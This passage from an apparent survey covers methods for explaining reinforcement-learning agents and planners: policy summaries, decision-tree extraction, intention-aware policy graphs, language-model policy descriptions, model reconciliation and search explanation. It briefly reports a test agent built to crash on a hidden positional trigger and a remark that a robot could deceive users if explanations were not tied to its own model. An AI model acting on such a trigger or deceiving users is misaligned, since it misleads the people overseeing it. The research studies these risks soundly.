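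A score of 0.46 still means that more than half of the predictions failed. The predictions also depend on the explanation, so the test may be easier for an explanation that makes a few simple claims. Kim and colleagues had no human participants. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing criteria can rank explanations differently, so another measure might change the order of the methods.

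Running the policy on edited states shows what the agent responds to, but not what it expects. Kim and colleagues also asked about agents' future plans, and testing raised those scores from 0.15 to 0.48, but each prediction concerned a single action in an edited state. Suppose one robot's belief map contains a 0.3 chance of falling into a ditch, while another robot has only learned to turn right when it sees a ditch. If the ditch is removed, both robots will turn left, provided the first has learned the difference between the two scenes.

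## Explaining a learned policy as a whole

A manager deciding whether the delivery robot can work unsupervised wants to know how it behaves in general. With only explanations of single actions, she would have to choose which actions to ask about and guess the rest of its behavior.

The manager's question has no close counterpart for a single prediction. A classifier's accuracy on each kind of input shows much of what it does in general, because it usually doesn't influence which inputs come next and people can judge each output on its own. A policy does influence which states come next, so the manager needs to know both what the robot does in a state and which states it gets into. Some behaviour, such as digging a tunnel in Breakout, also takes many actions, and no single action reveals it.

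Researchers have tried showing people selected moments of an agent's behaviour, replacing the network with a policy that people can read, and inferring the agent's goal from its behaviour. An agent that behaves well only in the states people see is a hard case for all three methods. For example, the robot might drive well on clear routes but drive straight into a barrier because it never met one in training.

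### Showing chosen moments

The manager could simply watch the robot, but most of what she saw would be dull, and she might stop paying attention before anything important happened. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select short clips instead. They compare these to the videos that sports scouts make of players, except that theirs are meant to include failures. Their program looks for states where the choice of action matters most, which it measures by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action values:

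$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

At the junction the gap is $5 - (-1) = 6$. On the right-hand path it is 2, because turning back just wastes two steps.

With the settings that Amir and Amir used, the program works as follows:

1. Run the agent in simulation and compute $I(s)$ at every step.
2. Add a clip around the current state if the summary has fewer than five clips. If it already has five, replace the least important one, provided the current state is more important.
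3. Make each clip 40 states long, with ten of them after the important state, and skip the next 50 states so that clips don't overlap.
4. Stop after 50 simulations.

They tested the summaries on 40 people, using three Ms. Pacman agents with different amounts of training. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better player. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with these clips as with random ones, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips were especially misleading when participants compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on.

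The five most important states can all be alike, so Amir and Amir also tried a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces it if the new state is more important. In a second study, with 48 people, this improved the odds of telling the two weakest agents apart by a factor of 4.2. Participants often mentioned that the weaker agent's summary showed a ghost catching it. This counts against the description of HIGHLIGHTS in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) as finding clips of an agent's best performance.

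This measure of importance can rate uneventful moments highly. A driver on a bridge can always swerve off it, so every moment on the bridge has a large gap between the best and worst actions. *I Don't Think So* (2021) therefore uses the gap between the best and second-best actions, and builds summaries from moments where two agents disagree. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that important states need not be the ones an agent should aim for. The depot is the robot's goal, but its importance is zero because the run ends there and the robot has no more actions to choose. Clips also don't show why the agent preferred its action, which is one reason to combine them with reward decomposition, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) does.

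A summary could miss the robot's trouble with barriers in two ways. If a barrier appears in one run in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that none of 50 simulations will include one. Even if every simulation includes a barrier, the robot's values don't account for it, so the gap in front of the barrier stays at 2 and clips of the junction fill the summary. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would be more likely to keep a clip of the crash. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people consider important. They also found that participants' confidence didn't always match their accuracy, and suggest that people who watch a short summary are unaware of what it leaves out.

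### Searching for a trigger

In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built an agent that drove a simulated car normally until the car was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen. It then tried to hit other cars. They told thirteen graduate students what the fault was, showed them two clips of it, and asked them to work out what triggered it.

Five of them had 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips to watch. The other eight used ASQ-IT, which retrieves recorded clips that match a query. A user might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4.

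| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Had the exact trigger among their first guesses | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |

Three of the five people who used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had the right answer but replaced it with a vaguer one. They couldn't call up clips to test it, and the clips they had often showed a near-crash but not the moment that triggered it. Thirteen people are too few to show which system is better, especially since the two groups started with different guesses.

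The students also knew that there was a trigger to find. A manager who has never thought of barriers won't ask for clips of them. The car interface allowed 30,000 queries, and each student tried about six while checking their guesses. ASQ-IT searches existing recordings, so it can't retrieve a clip of a barrier if the robot never met one during recording.

Another way to choose clips is to predict what people will infer from them. *Toward robust policy summarization*, by Lage, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, describes earlier work that makes an assumption about how people learn from examples, then selects the examples from which a person could best reconstruct the policy. The quality of the summary is limited by how accurate that assumption is.

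### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. An engineer could record the states a network encounters and the actions it takes, then train a tree to copy it as she would train any classifier. But a tree that copies the network correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. A mistake may put the tree in a state that the network would have avoided. The recordings contain few examples of such states, so further mistakes become more likely.

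An existing algorithm, DAgger, handles the unfamiliar states by running the tree, recording what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches, adding these examples to the training data and retraining the tree. But it treats all mistakes as equally bad, even though some reduce the reward much more than others. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a task in which one policy disagrees with the network at a single step and earns nothing, while another agrees with it at a single step and earns nearly the full reward.

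Their algorithm, VIPER, gives more weight to states where a mistake would be costly:

1. Run the current policy several times (in the first round, the network itself) and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from the data, choosing each state with probability proportional to

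$$\tilde\ell(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

4. Train a decision tree on this set, and return to step 1.
5. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best.

Here $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the network's values. If the network always takes the action with the highest $Q^*$, $\tilde\ell(s)$ is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses. A recorded visit to the junction is therefore three times as likely to enter the training set as a visit to the right-hand path.

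Bastani and colleagues proved a guarantee for a closely related algorithm. With DAgger, the guaranteed limit on lost reward can grow with the square of the length of the run. With their weighting, it grows only in proportion to the length, as long as the copy is accurate in the critical states. The proof doesn't cover decision trees, but the weighting made the trees much smaller in practice. In Atari Pong, with the state given as a few positions and speeds rather than an image, these were the smallest trees that reached each score:

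| Score (maximum 21) | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

A VIPER decision tree with three nodes got a perfect score at balancing a pole on a cart. For a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes and scored slightly lower than the neural network (4,014 against 4,189).

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because software can prove things about them. In a simplified Pong where the player only has to keep the ball in play, both the network and a 31-node tree scored perfectly in testing. A solver then checked every starting position in a specified region and found one from which the tree could lose. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle wavers and may miss it. The researchers added one question to the top of the tree, ran the solver again and proved that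 the new tree never loses from any starting position in the region.

A summary of the tree's games would probably not have revealed that the robot can't handle barriers, so a proof is the most promising way to find this flaw. A proof requires a model of how the robot and its surroundings move, which is why Bastani and colleagues could not prove the same thing for Atari Pong. It also requires someone to have thought of barriers and included them in the tree's inputs.

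The proof applies only to the tree. The original Pong network did not have the flaw that the solver found, and Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had others. If an engineer installs the tree in the robot, the tree's rules are faithful because they are the policy. But if she keeps the network and uses the tree to describe it, she may attribute the tree's faults to the network and miss some of the network's own. A tree copied from runs without barriers will have no rule about barriers, however the network would respond to one.

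### Readable from the start

Training a readable policy directly would avoid differences between a network and its readable copy, but this can be difficult. Bastani and colleagues tried an older method that trains a tree by reinforcement learning, and after 200,000 runs of the pole-balancing task the tree scored 104 out of 200. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also optimises trees directly, and shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

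A tree policy can be too large to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action, but that people can't work through a deep tree. It also notes that recent readable policies for video games rely on a neural network to find the objects on the screen. As with the BDI rover, a readable rule such as "if there is a barrier, stop" is then only as reliable as the network that recognises the barrier.

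### Inferring purposes from behaviour

Clips and rules do not show what the agent is trying to achieve. A policy graph can help with this, and building one requires only a record of the agent's behaviour. Its nodes are simplified states and its edges are actions, labelled with the probability of each action and of the state it leads to. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a policy graph used to answer three questions: what the agent will do in a kind of state, when it takes a certain action, and why it did not take that action in a given state. However, these answers refer only to the agent's immediate circumstances, not its goals.

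In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) added the goals. In their method, which Montese later applied to driving, an agent's "intention" to fulfil a desire is its probability of eventually doing so. For a robot that turns right 95% of the time, the probability of reaching the depot is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.7 = 0.985$. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues attribute an intention only where this probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5.

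Four policies show how much this score owes to the ease of reaching the depot, the problem that Montese noted:

| Policy | Score for the depot | Position between worst and best | Score if workers fill the ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Right 95% of the time | 0.985 | 95% | 1 |
| Coin toss | 0.85 | 50% | 1 |
| Always left | 0.7 | 0% | 1 |

All four exceed the threshold, including the robot that always takes the path more likely to fail. Filling the ditch then raises three of the scores, even though no policy has changed.

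Montese proposes computing the highest attainable score as well, though this is still work in progress. It would show that the robot that always turns left falls short (0.7 against 1), but not that 0.7 is also the lowest possible score. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) uses both the highest and lowest scores. Its "intention-quotient" measures how close a policy comes to the best one for reaching a goal, and its "scope of agency" is the gap between the best and the worst. With the ditch filled, that gap is zero, so the robot's choice of path is no evidence that it wants to reach the depot. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which an agent with perfect knowledge intends an outcome only if it makes that outcome as likely as possible. By that standard, even the robot that turns right 95% of the time does not intend to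 reach the depot.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested their graphs on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup. They observed 1,500 games for each graph and proposed desires the agents might have, such as delivering soup. For one agent, the method attributed an intention 77% of the time, and the average probability that the agent would fulfil it was 91%. For the agents that delivered soup in another kitchen, the method could attribute intentions only about 15% of the time.

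Good scores of this kind don't guarantee that the graph captures the policy. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also turned their graphs back into policies and ran them in the game. In a kitchen where a counter separates the cooks, one agent averaged 108 points, but the policy rebuilt from its graph scored zero. Once the graph included the other cook's position, the rebuilt policy did as well as the agent. The intention scores hardly differed between the two graphs, so they didn't show that the first graph lacked essential information.

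The same agent later reached a state that was not in its graph. It stood beside the serving counter holding soup, with an onion in front of it, and alternated between interacting with the onion and turning. The method marked this stretch as unexplained. The method could flag a barrier in the same way, but only after the robot had encountered one, and only if the graph's descriptions of states mention barriers. Otherwise the graph represents the path with a barrier and the path without one as the same node, and the robot's score for the depot stays high.

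### Describing a policy in words

A language model can turn any of this material into ordinary prose. *From Actions to Words* (2025) works toward written summaries of whole policies, and its user study uses HIGHLIGHTS clips as the baseline. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain individual actions instead. They use DAgger to distil the whole policy into a decision tree, follow the tree from the current state to the action, and give the rules along that path to a language model.

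They tested this on simulated rescue workers, whose policies they wrote by hand so that they knew the correct explanations. A "rescue" agent clears rubble and helps victims as it finds them. A "search" agent explores every room first. The most revealing states were those where both would take the same action now but different actions next. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, explained the current action and then used its explanation to predict the next one. The table gives the share it got right, over 20 cases each:

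| What GPT-4 received | Rescue: strategy | Rescue: next action | Search: strategy | Search: next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from the tree | 90% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Examples of the agent's states and actions | 60% | 80% | 0% | 5% |
| No information about the agent's behaviour | 70% | 80% | 0% | 30% |

Without the rules, GPT-4 assumed that the agent was doing what a rescue worker ought to do, even when the agent walked a fixed route and ignored the victims. This is a serious weakness when an agent behaves well only in familiar states, because the model assumes it behaves well in unfamiliar ones too. A model told only that the robot delivers parcels may well write that it stops for barriers. The rules corrected the assumption in most cases, but they come from a tree, which can only reflect states that came up while it was learning. They also cover only the current decision. When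 a rescue agent was about to complete its immediate goal, GPT-4 predicted its next action correctly 40% of the time with the rules and 75% with the examples.

Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict the agent's next action. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with explanations based on the rules as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations based on examples. This suggests the examples were worse than no explanation. People did about as well with the rule-based explanations as with those written by a human expert.

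However, participants liked the two kinds of machine-written explanation about equally and could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but had still rated it as equally good or better, because it could have been true of a different agent.

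## Explaining plans made from a model

People write down what each action requires and what it changes, and a planner combines these descriptions into a plan that reaches a stated goal. Methods for explaining learned policies try to recover much of this information. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, therefore argued that planners are well placed to give the explanations that DARPA wanted from learned systems. A planner's programmers can also trace each choice its algorithm makes, but an explanation in the algorithm's own terms means little to most users.

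### Preconditions, effects and causal links

In classical planning, the simplest kind, the outcome of every action is certain. The model consists of an initial state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can take it) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the agent takes it and the goal holds at the end. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower total cost.

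Suppose the depot is locked and the delivery robot can get the key from a kiosk. Its plan has three actions:

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Take the key | The kiosk is open | The robot has the key |
| Unlock the depot | The robot has the key | The depot is unlocked |
| Enter the depot | The depot is unlocked | The robot is in the depot (the goal) |

A causal link connects an action to a later action or goal that needs one of its effects. To explain why the robot took the key, a program follows the links forward from that action. Taking the key lets the robot unlock the depot, which lets it enter. If the robot also rang a bell on the way, no link would lead from that action. The robot could reach the goal without ringing the bell, so a plan with such an action can't be optimal.

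Causal links are most useful when the two actions they connect are far apart. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did this to meet the evening peak, when the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure.

Preconditions can also explain why an agent changes its plan. In another of their examples, an underwater vehicle detected at time 215 that two waypoints were not connected, though its plan relied on that connection at time 401. The software had listed the facts that the plan depended on, so it could report at once which later action would fail and why, whereas a reactive robot has no list of later actions to check.

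In a plan as short as the robot's, however, the links show only what is already obvious, such as what the key is for. Fox and colleagues suggest that someone who asks "why did you do that?" about a short plan usually means "why didn't you do what I would have done?"

### Replanning with the user's alternative

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans for three tasks and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and about 90% of all 168 were about why the plan was one way rather than another. The most common type, with 75 questions, was about why an action was in the plan at all.

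Their method answers "why A rather than B?" by making a plan that includes B:

1. Turn the question into a constraint $\phi$, such as "the plan must include action B".
2. Add the constraint to the planning model $\Pi$. The result, $\Pi \times \phi$, is a model whose plans all work in $\Pi$ and also satisfy $\phi$. To force an action into the plan, for example, the program gives that action an extra effect, "B has been done", and adds this fact to the goal.
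3. Run the same planner on the new model.
4. Show the user both plans and their costs.

The user can then add more constraints. If the user asked "why not left?" at the junction, the robot would have to plan a left turn, and the comparison would show −1 for left and 5 for right.

In Krarup and colleagues' main example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, store pallets in about 20.0 time units. A user asks why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, and the planner finds that a plan in which Tom loads it takes 23.5. The user might also ask why Tom doesn't prepare a certain shelf. The planner then has Tom prepare the shelf for no reason and carry on as before, which takes 23.0. Krarup and colleagues therefore offer a stricter constraint that requires a chain of causal links from the requested action to the goal. With this constraint, the plan takes 29.0.

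Such a comparison can show that an alternative is worse without showing why. Fox and colleagues give an example with two planetary rovers. When they barred the first rover from taking a rock sample, the new plan took 63 time units instead of 53, and the second rover did all the work. To find out why, they required the planner to use the first rover somewhere in the plan, and the planner sent it on a pointless drive. The reason was that the first rover couldn't reach the soil site and didn't carry the right camera, so the rock sample was the only useful job it could do.

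Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, get closer to a reason by identifying what would go wrong without the agent's choice. Their agent schedules hospital nurses and receives a penalty for each rule it breaks, such as 7 points for scheduling one nurse for a night shift that needs three, or 3 points for ignoring a nurse's preference. To explain an assignment, the program works out a schedule without it and looks for penalties that the original schedule avoided. It can then report that the agent made the assignment because the shift would otherwise have been understaffed.

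A fixed Python program puts these answers into words, and users of Krarup's system choose from seven question forms. A language model could word the answers and also let people ask questions in their own words, which it would translate into constraints. But it might choose the wrong constraint, and the planner would then answer a different question from the one the user asked. It might also describe the plans wrongly. This second error is easier to catch, because a program can check a statement about a plan against the preconditions and effects in the planning model.

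Some evidence suggests that people like comparing plans. Krarup and colleagues had 20 volunteers question the warehouse plan. All of them saw the original and alternative plans, but only ten saw the differences highlighted. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. Since both groups saw the alternative plans, the study doesn't show how much those plans helped. It also didn't test whether anyone understood the planner better, and some participants still wanted to know the logic behind each action.

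### When the user has a different model

Suppose the bystander doesn't know about the ice that makes the left path dangerous. She values left at 8 and right at 5, so she expects the robot to turn left. If she asks "why not left?" and learns that left is worth −1, the number will puzzle her as much as the robot's right turn did.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat this as a disagreement between two models of the same task. Let $C(\pi, \mathcal{M})$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $\mathcal{M}$, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and let $C^*_{\mathcal{M}}$ be the cost of the best plan in that model. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ is optimal in the robot's model $\mathcal{M}^R$ but not in the user's model $\mathcal{M}^H$:

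$$C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^R) = C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R}, \qquad C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^H) > C^*_{\mathcal{M}^H}$$

To compare the models, a function $\Gamma$ breaks each one into separate statements, such as "there is ice on the left path at the start" or "unlocking the depot requires the key". A correction either adds a statement that only the robot's model contains or removes one that only the user's model contains. An explanation is a set of corrections, which changes the user's model into a new model $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$. It is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the new model. The minimally complete explanation is the smallest set that achieves this:

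$$\min_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}} \bigl|\Gamma(\widehat{\mathcal{M}}) \,\triangle\, \Gamma(\mathcal{M}^H)\bigr| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$$

The symbol $\triangle$ picks out the statements that are in one set but not the other, so the formula counts corrections.

The definition assumes that actions have certain outcomes. To apply it at the junction, one can look for the highest expected return instead of the lowest cost. Suppose the bystander also doesn't know that the right-hand path passes a kiosk:

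| Corrections | Left | Right | Is turning right optimal for her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | No |
| Kiosk on the right | 8 | 5 | No |
| Ice on the left | −1 | 5 | Yes |
| Both | −1 | 5 | Yes |

The minimally complete explanation is "there is ice on the left path". This one correction is enough only because she already knows how often the robot slides on ice. If she thought it slid one time in 20 rather than six times in 20, she would still value the left path at $8 - 30 \times 0.05 = 6.5$, and the robot would have to correct her estimate of the sliding rate too.

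A bystander who knows everything the robot knows doesn't need her model corrected, but she may still be puzzled because she hasn't worked out what each path is worth. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes explanations that help users reason from explanations that correct their model. Comparing two plans helps users reason.

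LIME and SHAP give everyone the same scores, whatever the listener believes. An odd score, such as the weight on "Posting" in the classifier of posts about atheism, points to a fault in the classifier. In model reconciliation, the robot may be right and the listener mistaken about the task, so two people may need different explanations of the same action. A classifier's diagnosis may likewise seem strange to a doctor who hasn't seen the patient's blood test, until someone mentions the result. But a classifier contains no explicit statements about what actions require and lead to, so there is little besides its input to compare with the doctor's beliefs.

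### Finding the smallest explanation

The search for a minimally complete explanation starts from the user's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. For each corrected model, it runs a planner to check whether the robot's plan is now optimal. With $n$ differences, there can be $2^n$ models to check. To save time, the 2017 method first tries corrections that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the user would expect.

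Chakraborti and colleagues tested this on standard planning problems, creating the user's model by deleting random preconditions and effects. In four rover problems, the models differed in ten ways, and one or two corrections were enough. In four delivery problems with five differences, the explanation needed four or five corrections. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

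A minimal explanation can also stop working when the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. A user who knows none of this expects the robot to pick up a block and drive off. The correction "moving requires a tucked arm" is enough to make the robot's plan optimal in her model. But if she later learns that moving requires crouching too, she will expect a separate crouching action, so the plan will look wrong again.

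An explanation is monotonic if no further correction can undo it. For the Fetch robot, the smallest monotonic explanation is that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch and that moving requires crouching. In the rover problems, finding monotonic explanations took about 20 or more times as long as finding minimally complete ones.

Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, showed that the problem itself is hard. Some explanation always exists, because the robot can list every difference. The hard question is whether there is one with exactly $k$ corrections. When every action costs 1, the question has this form:

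$$\exists E\;\; \forall \pi' \text{ shorter than } \pi^*: \quad |E| = k,\;\; \pi^* \text{ works in } \mathcal{M}^H + E,\;\; \pi' \text{ does not}$$

Here $E$ is a set of corrections and $\mathcal{M}^H + E$ is the user's model after those corrections. Sreedharan and colleagues proved that this question is complete for the class $\Sigma^p_2$, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. One can check a proposed answer to an NP problem quickly, but checking a proposed explanation requires ruling out every shorter plan.

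Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) write in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* that most methods still search blindly through possible corrections to the model. They propose turning the problem into a game that existing software can solve. A "leader" chooses the corrections and carries out the robot's plan in the corrected model. A "follower" wins if the plan fails or the follower can find a shorter one. If the follower can't win, the corrections are an explanation. In preliminary tests, the game worked better than a second version in which random outcomes generate the possible shorter plans.

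### Testing corrections on people

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical study with the same main title as the 2017 paper, examined whether people explain plans this way themselves. Twenty-two people played a robot in a damaged building whose teammate had an outdated map. They explained 12 routes by marking corrections on the teammate's map. Twelve participants only had to show that each route was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People can therefore produce such explanations, but they did so mainly when the researchers asked them to be brief.

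Participants agreed more strongly that corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added notes, some of which compared the cost of the route with that of a particular alternative. Krarup's method provides this kind of comparison.

In a second experiment, 27 people played the human commander and judged whether the robot's routes were optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for an incorrect one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. A large majority of those who requested an explanation then judged correctly. This is limited evidence that the explanations helped, because the correct answer was usually "optimal" and no group judged the routes without access to explanations.

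People also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was already optimal on their own map, even though, by definition, they needed no corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to caution, which the scoring encouraged, and to the effort of finding the best route. The theory assumes users can plan as well as the robot can.

A plan that the user already expects may be much worse than the robot's best plan. In the experiment, the robot's optimal routes on average had a plan cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Routes that were optimal on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a plan cost of 16. At the junction, turning left to avoid the bystander's question would lower the robot's expected return from 5 to −1.

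### Explaining that no plan exists

If the kiosk is closed, the robot can't get the key, and there is no plan for entering the depot. To show that a plan exists, one can simply produce it. To show that none exists, one must account for everything the robot could try. Fox and colleagues point out that software can sometimes prove this by an exhaustive search, but that turning the search into a short argument is very hard. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues describes three ways to explain the failure:

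- An "excuse" changes the initial facts so that a plan exists. (If the kiosk were open, the robot could enter the depot.)
- An abstraction removes details until only a simple impossible task remains. (Whatever route the robot takes and however full its battery is, it can't enter a locked depot without a key.)
- A certificate describes a set of states that includes the initial state and excludes the goal, and that no action can leave. Here it would contain every state in which the kiosk is closed, the depot is locked and the robot is outside without the key.

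Only the certificate is a proof, but according to the survey, certificates in practice can be too complicated for end users and are mainly useful for debugging. The excuse is the easiest to act on. It resembles the counterfactual explanation that gives the income a loan applicant would have needed for approval.

Sometimes an agent can achieve each of its goals alone but not all of them together. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) describes explanations that give a smallest set of conflicting goals. For example, a robot with five deliveries to make by noon might explain that it can't reach both the harbour and the airport in time.

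A planner may also find no plan because it runs out of time. Krarup and colleagues added randomly generated constraints to standard problems, and in 86 of 840 cases the planner found no plan within the time limit. They couldn't establish whether one existed. If a user had asked for a plan that goes left in such a case, it would have been accurate to answer that the planner hadn't found one, but saying that none exists might have been false.

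### Wrong models, poor plans and unknown users

Model reconciliation changes only the user's model, bringing it closer to the robot's. If the ice melted yesterday but is still in the robot's model, the bystander is right to expect a left turn, and the "correction" gives her a false belief. The explanation is faithful to the robot's model, but that model is out of date, as with a belief map that still shows the ditch after workers have filled it. She can still see from the explanation exactly which statement to check, which she could not from a bare value of −1.

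Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this in their 2017 paper by letting the user dispute a correction so that the robot updates its model instead. Krarup's users can likewise conclude that the planner is wrong and keep their own plan. In *Change the World*, Lin and Bercher study the related problem of whether the planner's model can be changed to make a user's plan work. I think these replies are sound as long as the user can tell who is right. A bystander who can't see the left path can't check the robot's claim about the ice. The 2017 paper also notes that a robot could deceive people if designers dropped the rule that corrections must agree with its own model.

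The method also assumes that the robot's plan is optimal. Krarup and colleagues object that for tasks with durations and quantities, no algorithm can find an optimal plan in every case. In one of their tests, a problem about stacking crates, adding a randomly chosen constraint shortened the plan from 256 time units to about 171. A user who had asked that "why not?" question would have found a better plan. Comparing plans still works here because it doesn't assume that the first plan is the best. Chakraborti and colleagues' general definition of model reconciliation also allows a weaker requirement, that the corrections only have to bring the plan closer to optimal in the user's model.

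The assumption that the robot has the user's model may be the hardest to satisfy. The 2017 method needs that model in the same formal language as the robot's, and Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn it. Krarup's method avoids the problem by letting the user ask about what puzzles her, so the planner needs no information about her beliefs, though she must know the names of the actions and objects.

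Krarup and colleagues also describe a method by Sreedharan that finds one explanation for a set of possible user models. Suppose the robot can't tell whether the bystander is unaware of the ice or wrongly believes that something is blocking the right-hand path. It can say that there is ice on the left and that the right is clear. This works in both cases, but in each case she already knew one of the two facts. The more possible beliefs the robot has to cover, the more of its model it has to include in the explanation.

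## Why search-based agents are a separate problem of explanation

A robot that uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) chooses between a left and a right path by comparing them in thousands of simulated runs that nobody sees. If it turns right, it then deletes everything it recorded about the left path. Baier and Kaisers, in *Explainable Search* (2020), argue that explaining such a comparison is a separate research problem, and that researchers had long neglected it in favour of explaining neural networks.

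### The argument

Their argument has four steps:

1. A reactive policy doesn't contain the reasons for its actions. Training compares many outcomes, but leaves only a rule for acting or a set of values.
2. A search-based agent generates possible futures and compares them at the moment it decides.
3. Neither an account of the agent's whole policy nor an account of one isolated action conveys that comparison.
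4. Explaining a search therefore requires methods of its own.

The first step fits the reactive robot, whose two stored values, −1 and 5, don't record a ditch. But Yau's belief maps show that an agent can retain more than this from training. Baier and Kaisers knew of similar records and objected that they give only summary figures for the events someone chose to track. A belief map tracks every state, but it also merges all the possible futures into one set of expected visits, so it can't show which event would follow which.

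For the third step, Baier and Kaisers imagine two agents, one of which is a chess tutor that recommends a move to a student. The student wants to hear that the move increases the pressure on her opponent's rook, and what could happen next. An explanation of how the tutor plays chess in general would be too long or too abstract to help her, and a picture showing that the upper left corner of the board mattered most would give her too little information.

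The other example is a rescue robot in a partly collapsed building. Its supervisor wants to know how it plans to reach the first floor. It would not help her much to learn that moving left gives an 11% higher chance of clearing that floor within ten minutes. Both examples are plausible, but Baier and Kaisers did not test them on anyone.

### A plan that is never finished

Search needs new kinds of explanation, even though Krarup's planner also compares futures. Krarup's users ask about a plan that was complete before they saw it. An online search stops when time runs out, and its results depend on when that happens. The delivery robot, for example, would have turned left after two simulations and right after three.

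Chance can also affect which action a search-based agent chooses. In *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making* (2025), Baier, Keane and colleagues report that a working group at a September 2024 Dagstuhl seminar distinguished uncertainty about the environment from uncertainty that the algorithm adds. MCTS simulates at random, so with different random numbers it may recommend a different action in the same situation. If its few simulations of turning left all happen to reach the depot, the robot will turn left, and an honest explanation would have to mention that chance influenced the choice.

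The plan also changes between steps, because the agent searches again after every action. Baier and Kaisers's chess student might ask why the tutor has stopped attacking the rook and started fighting for the centre. To answer, the tutor must compare its current search with an earlier one, but a typical program has deleted most of the earlier search.

Finally, the user may know better than the agent. Baier and Kaisers point out that research on explaining plans usually assumes the agent's plan is optimal, so an explanation only has to correct the user. Policy summaries such as HIGHLIGHTS rest on the opposite assumption, that the user can judge the agent from examples. Neither assumption suits a search that ran out of time. A beginner will mostly rely on the chess tutor, but a grandmaster may have good reasons to disagree with it. The rescue supervisor receives information that the robot lacks.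 The contrast with planning is slightly overstated, since Chakraborti and colleagues had already let users dispute a correction.

### Six challenges

Baier and Kaisers set out six challenges for research on explaining search:

| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Hold a conversation | The student asks whether a knight move would work as well |
| Let information flow both ways | The supervisor tells the robot about a sensor reading it lacks |
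| Adapt to the user over time | The robot leaves out what it explained a few minutes ago |
| Consider explanations during the search | The robot acts more predictably while its supervisor is busy |
| Explain options the search hardly examined | The student asks why the recommended move is so timid |
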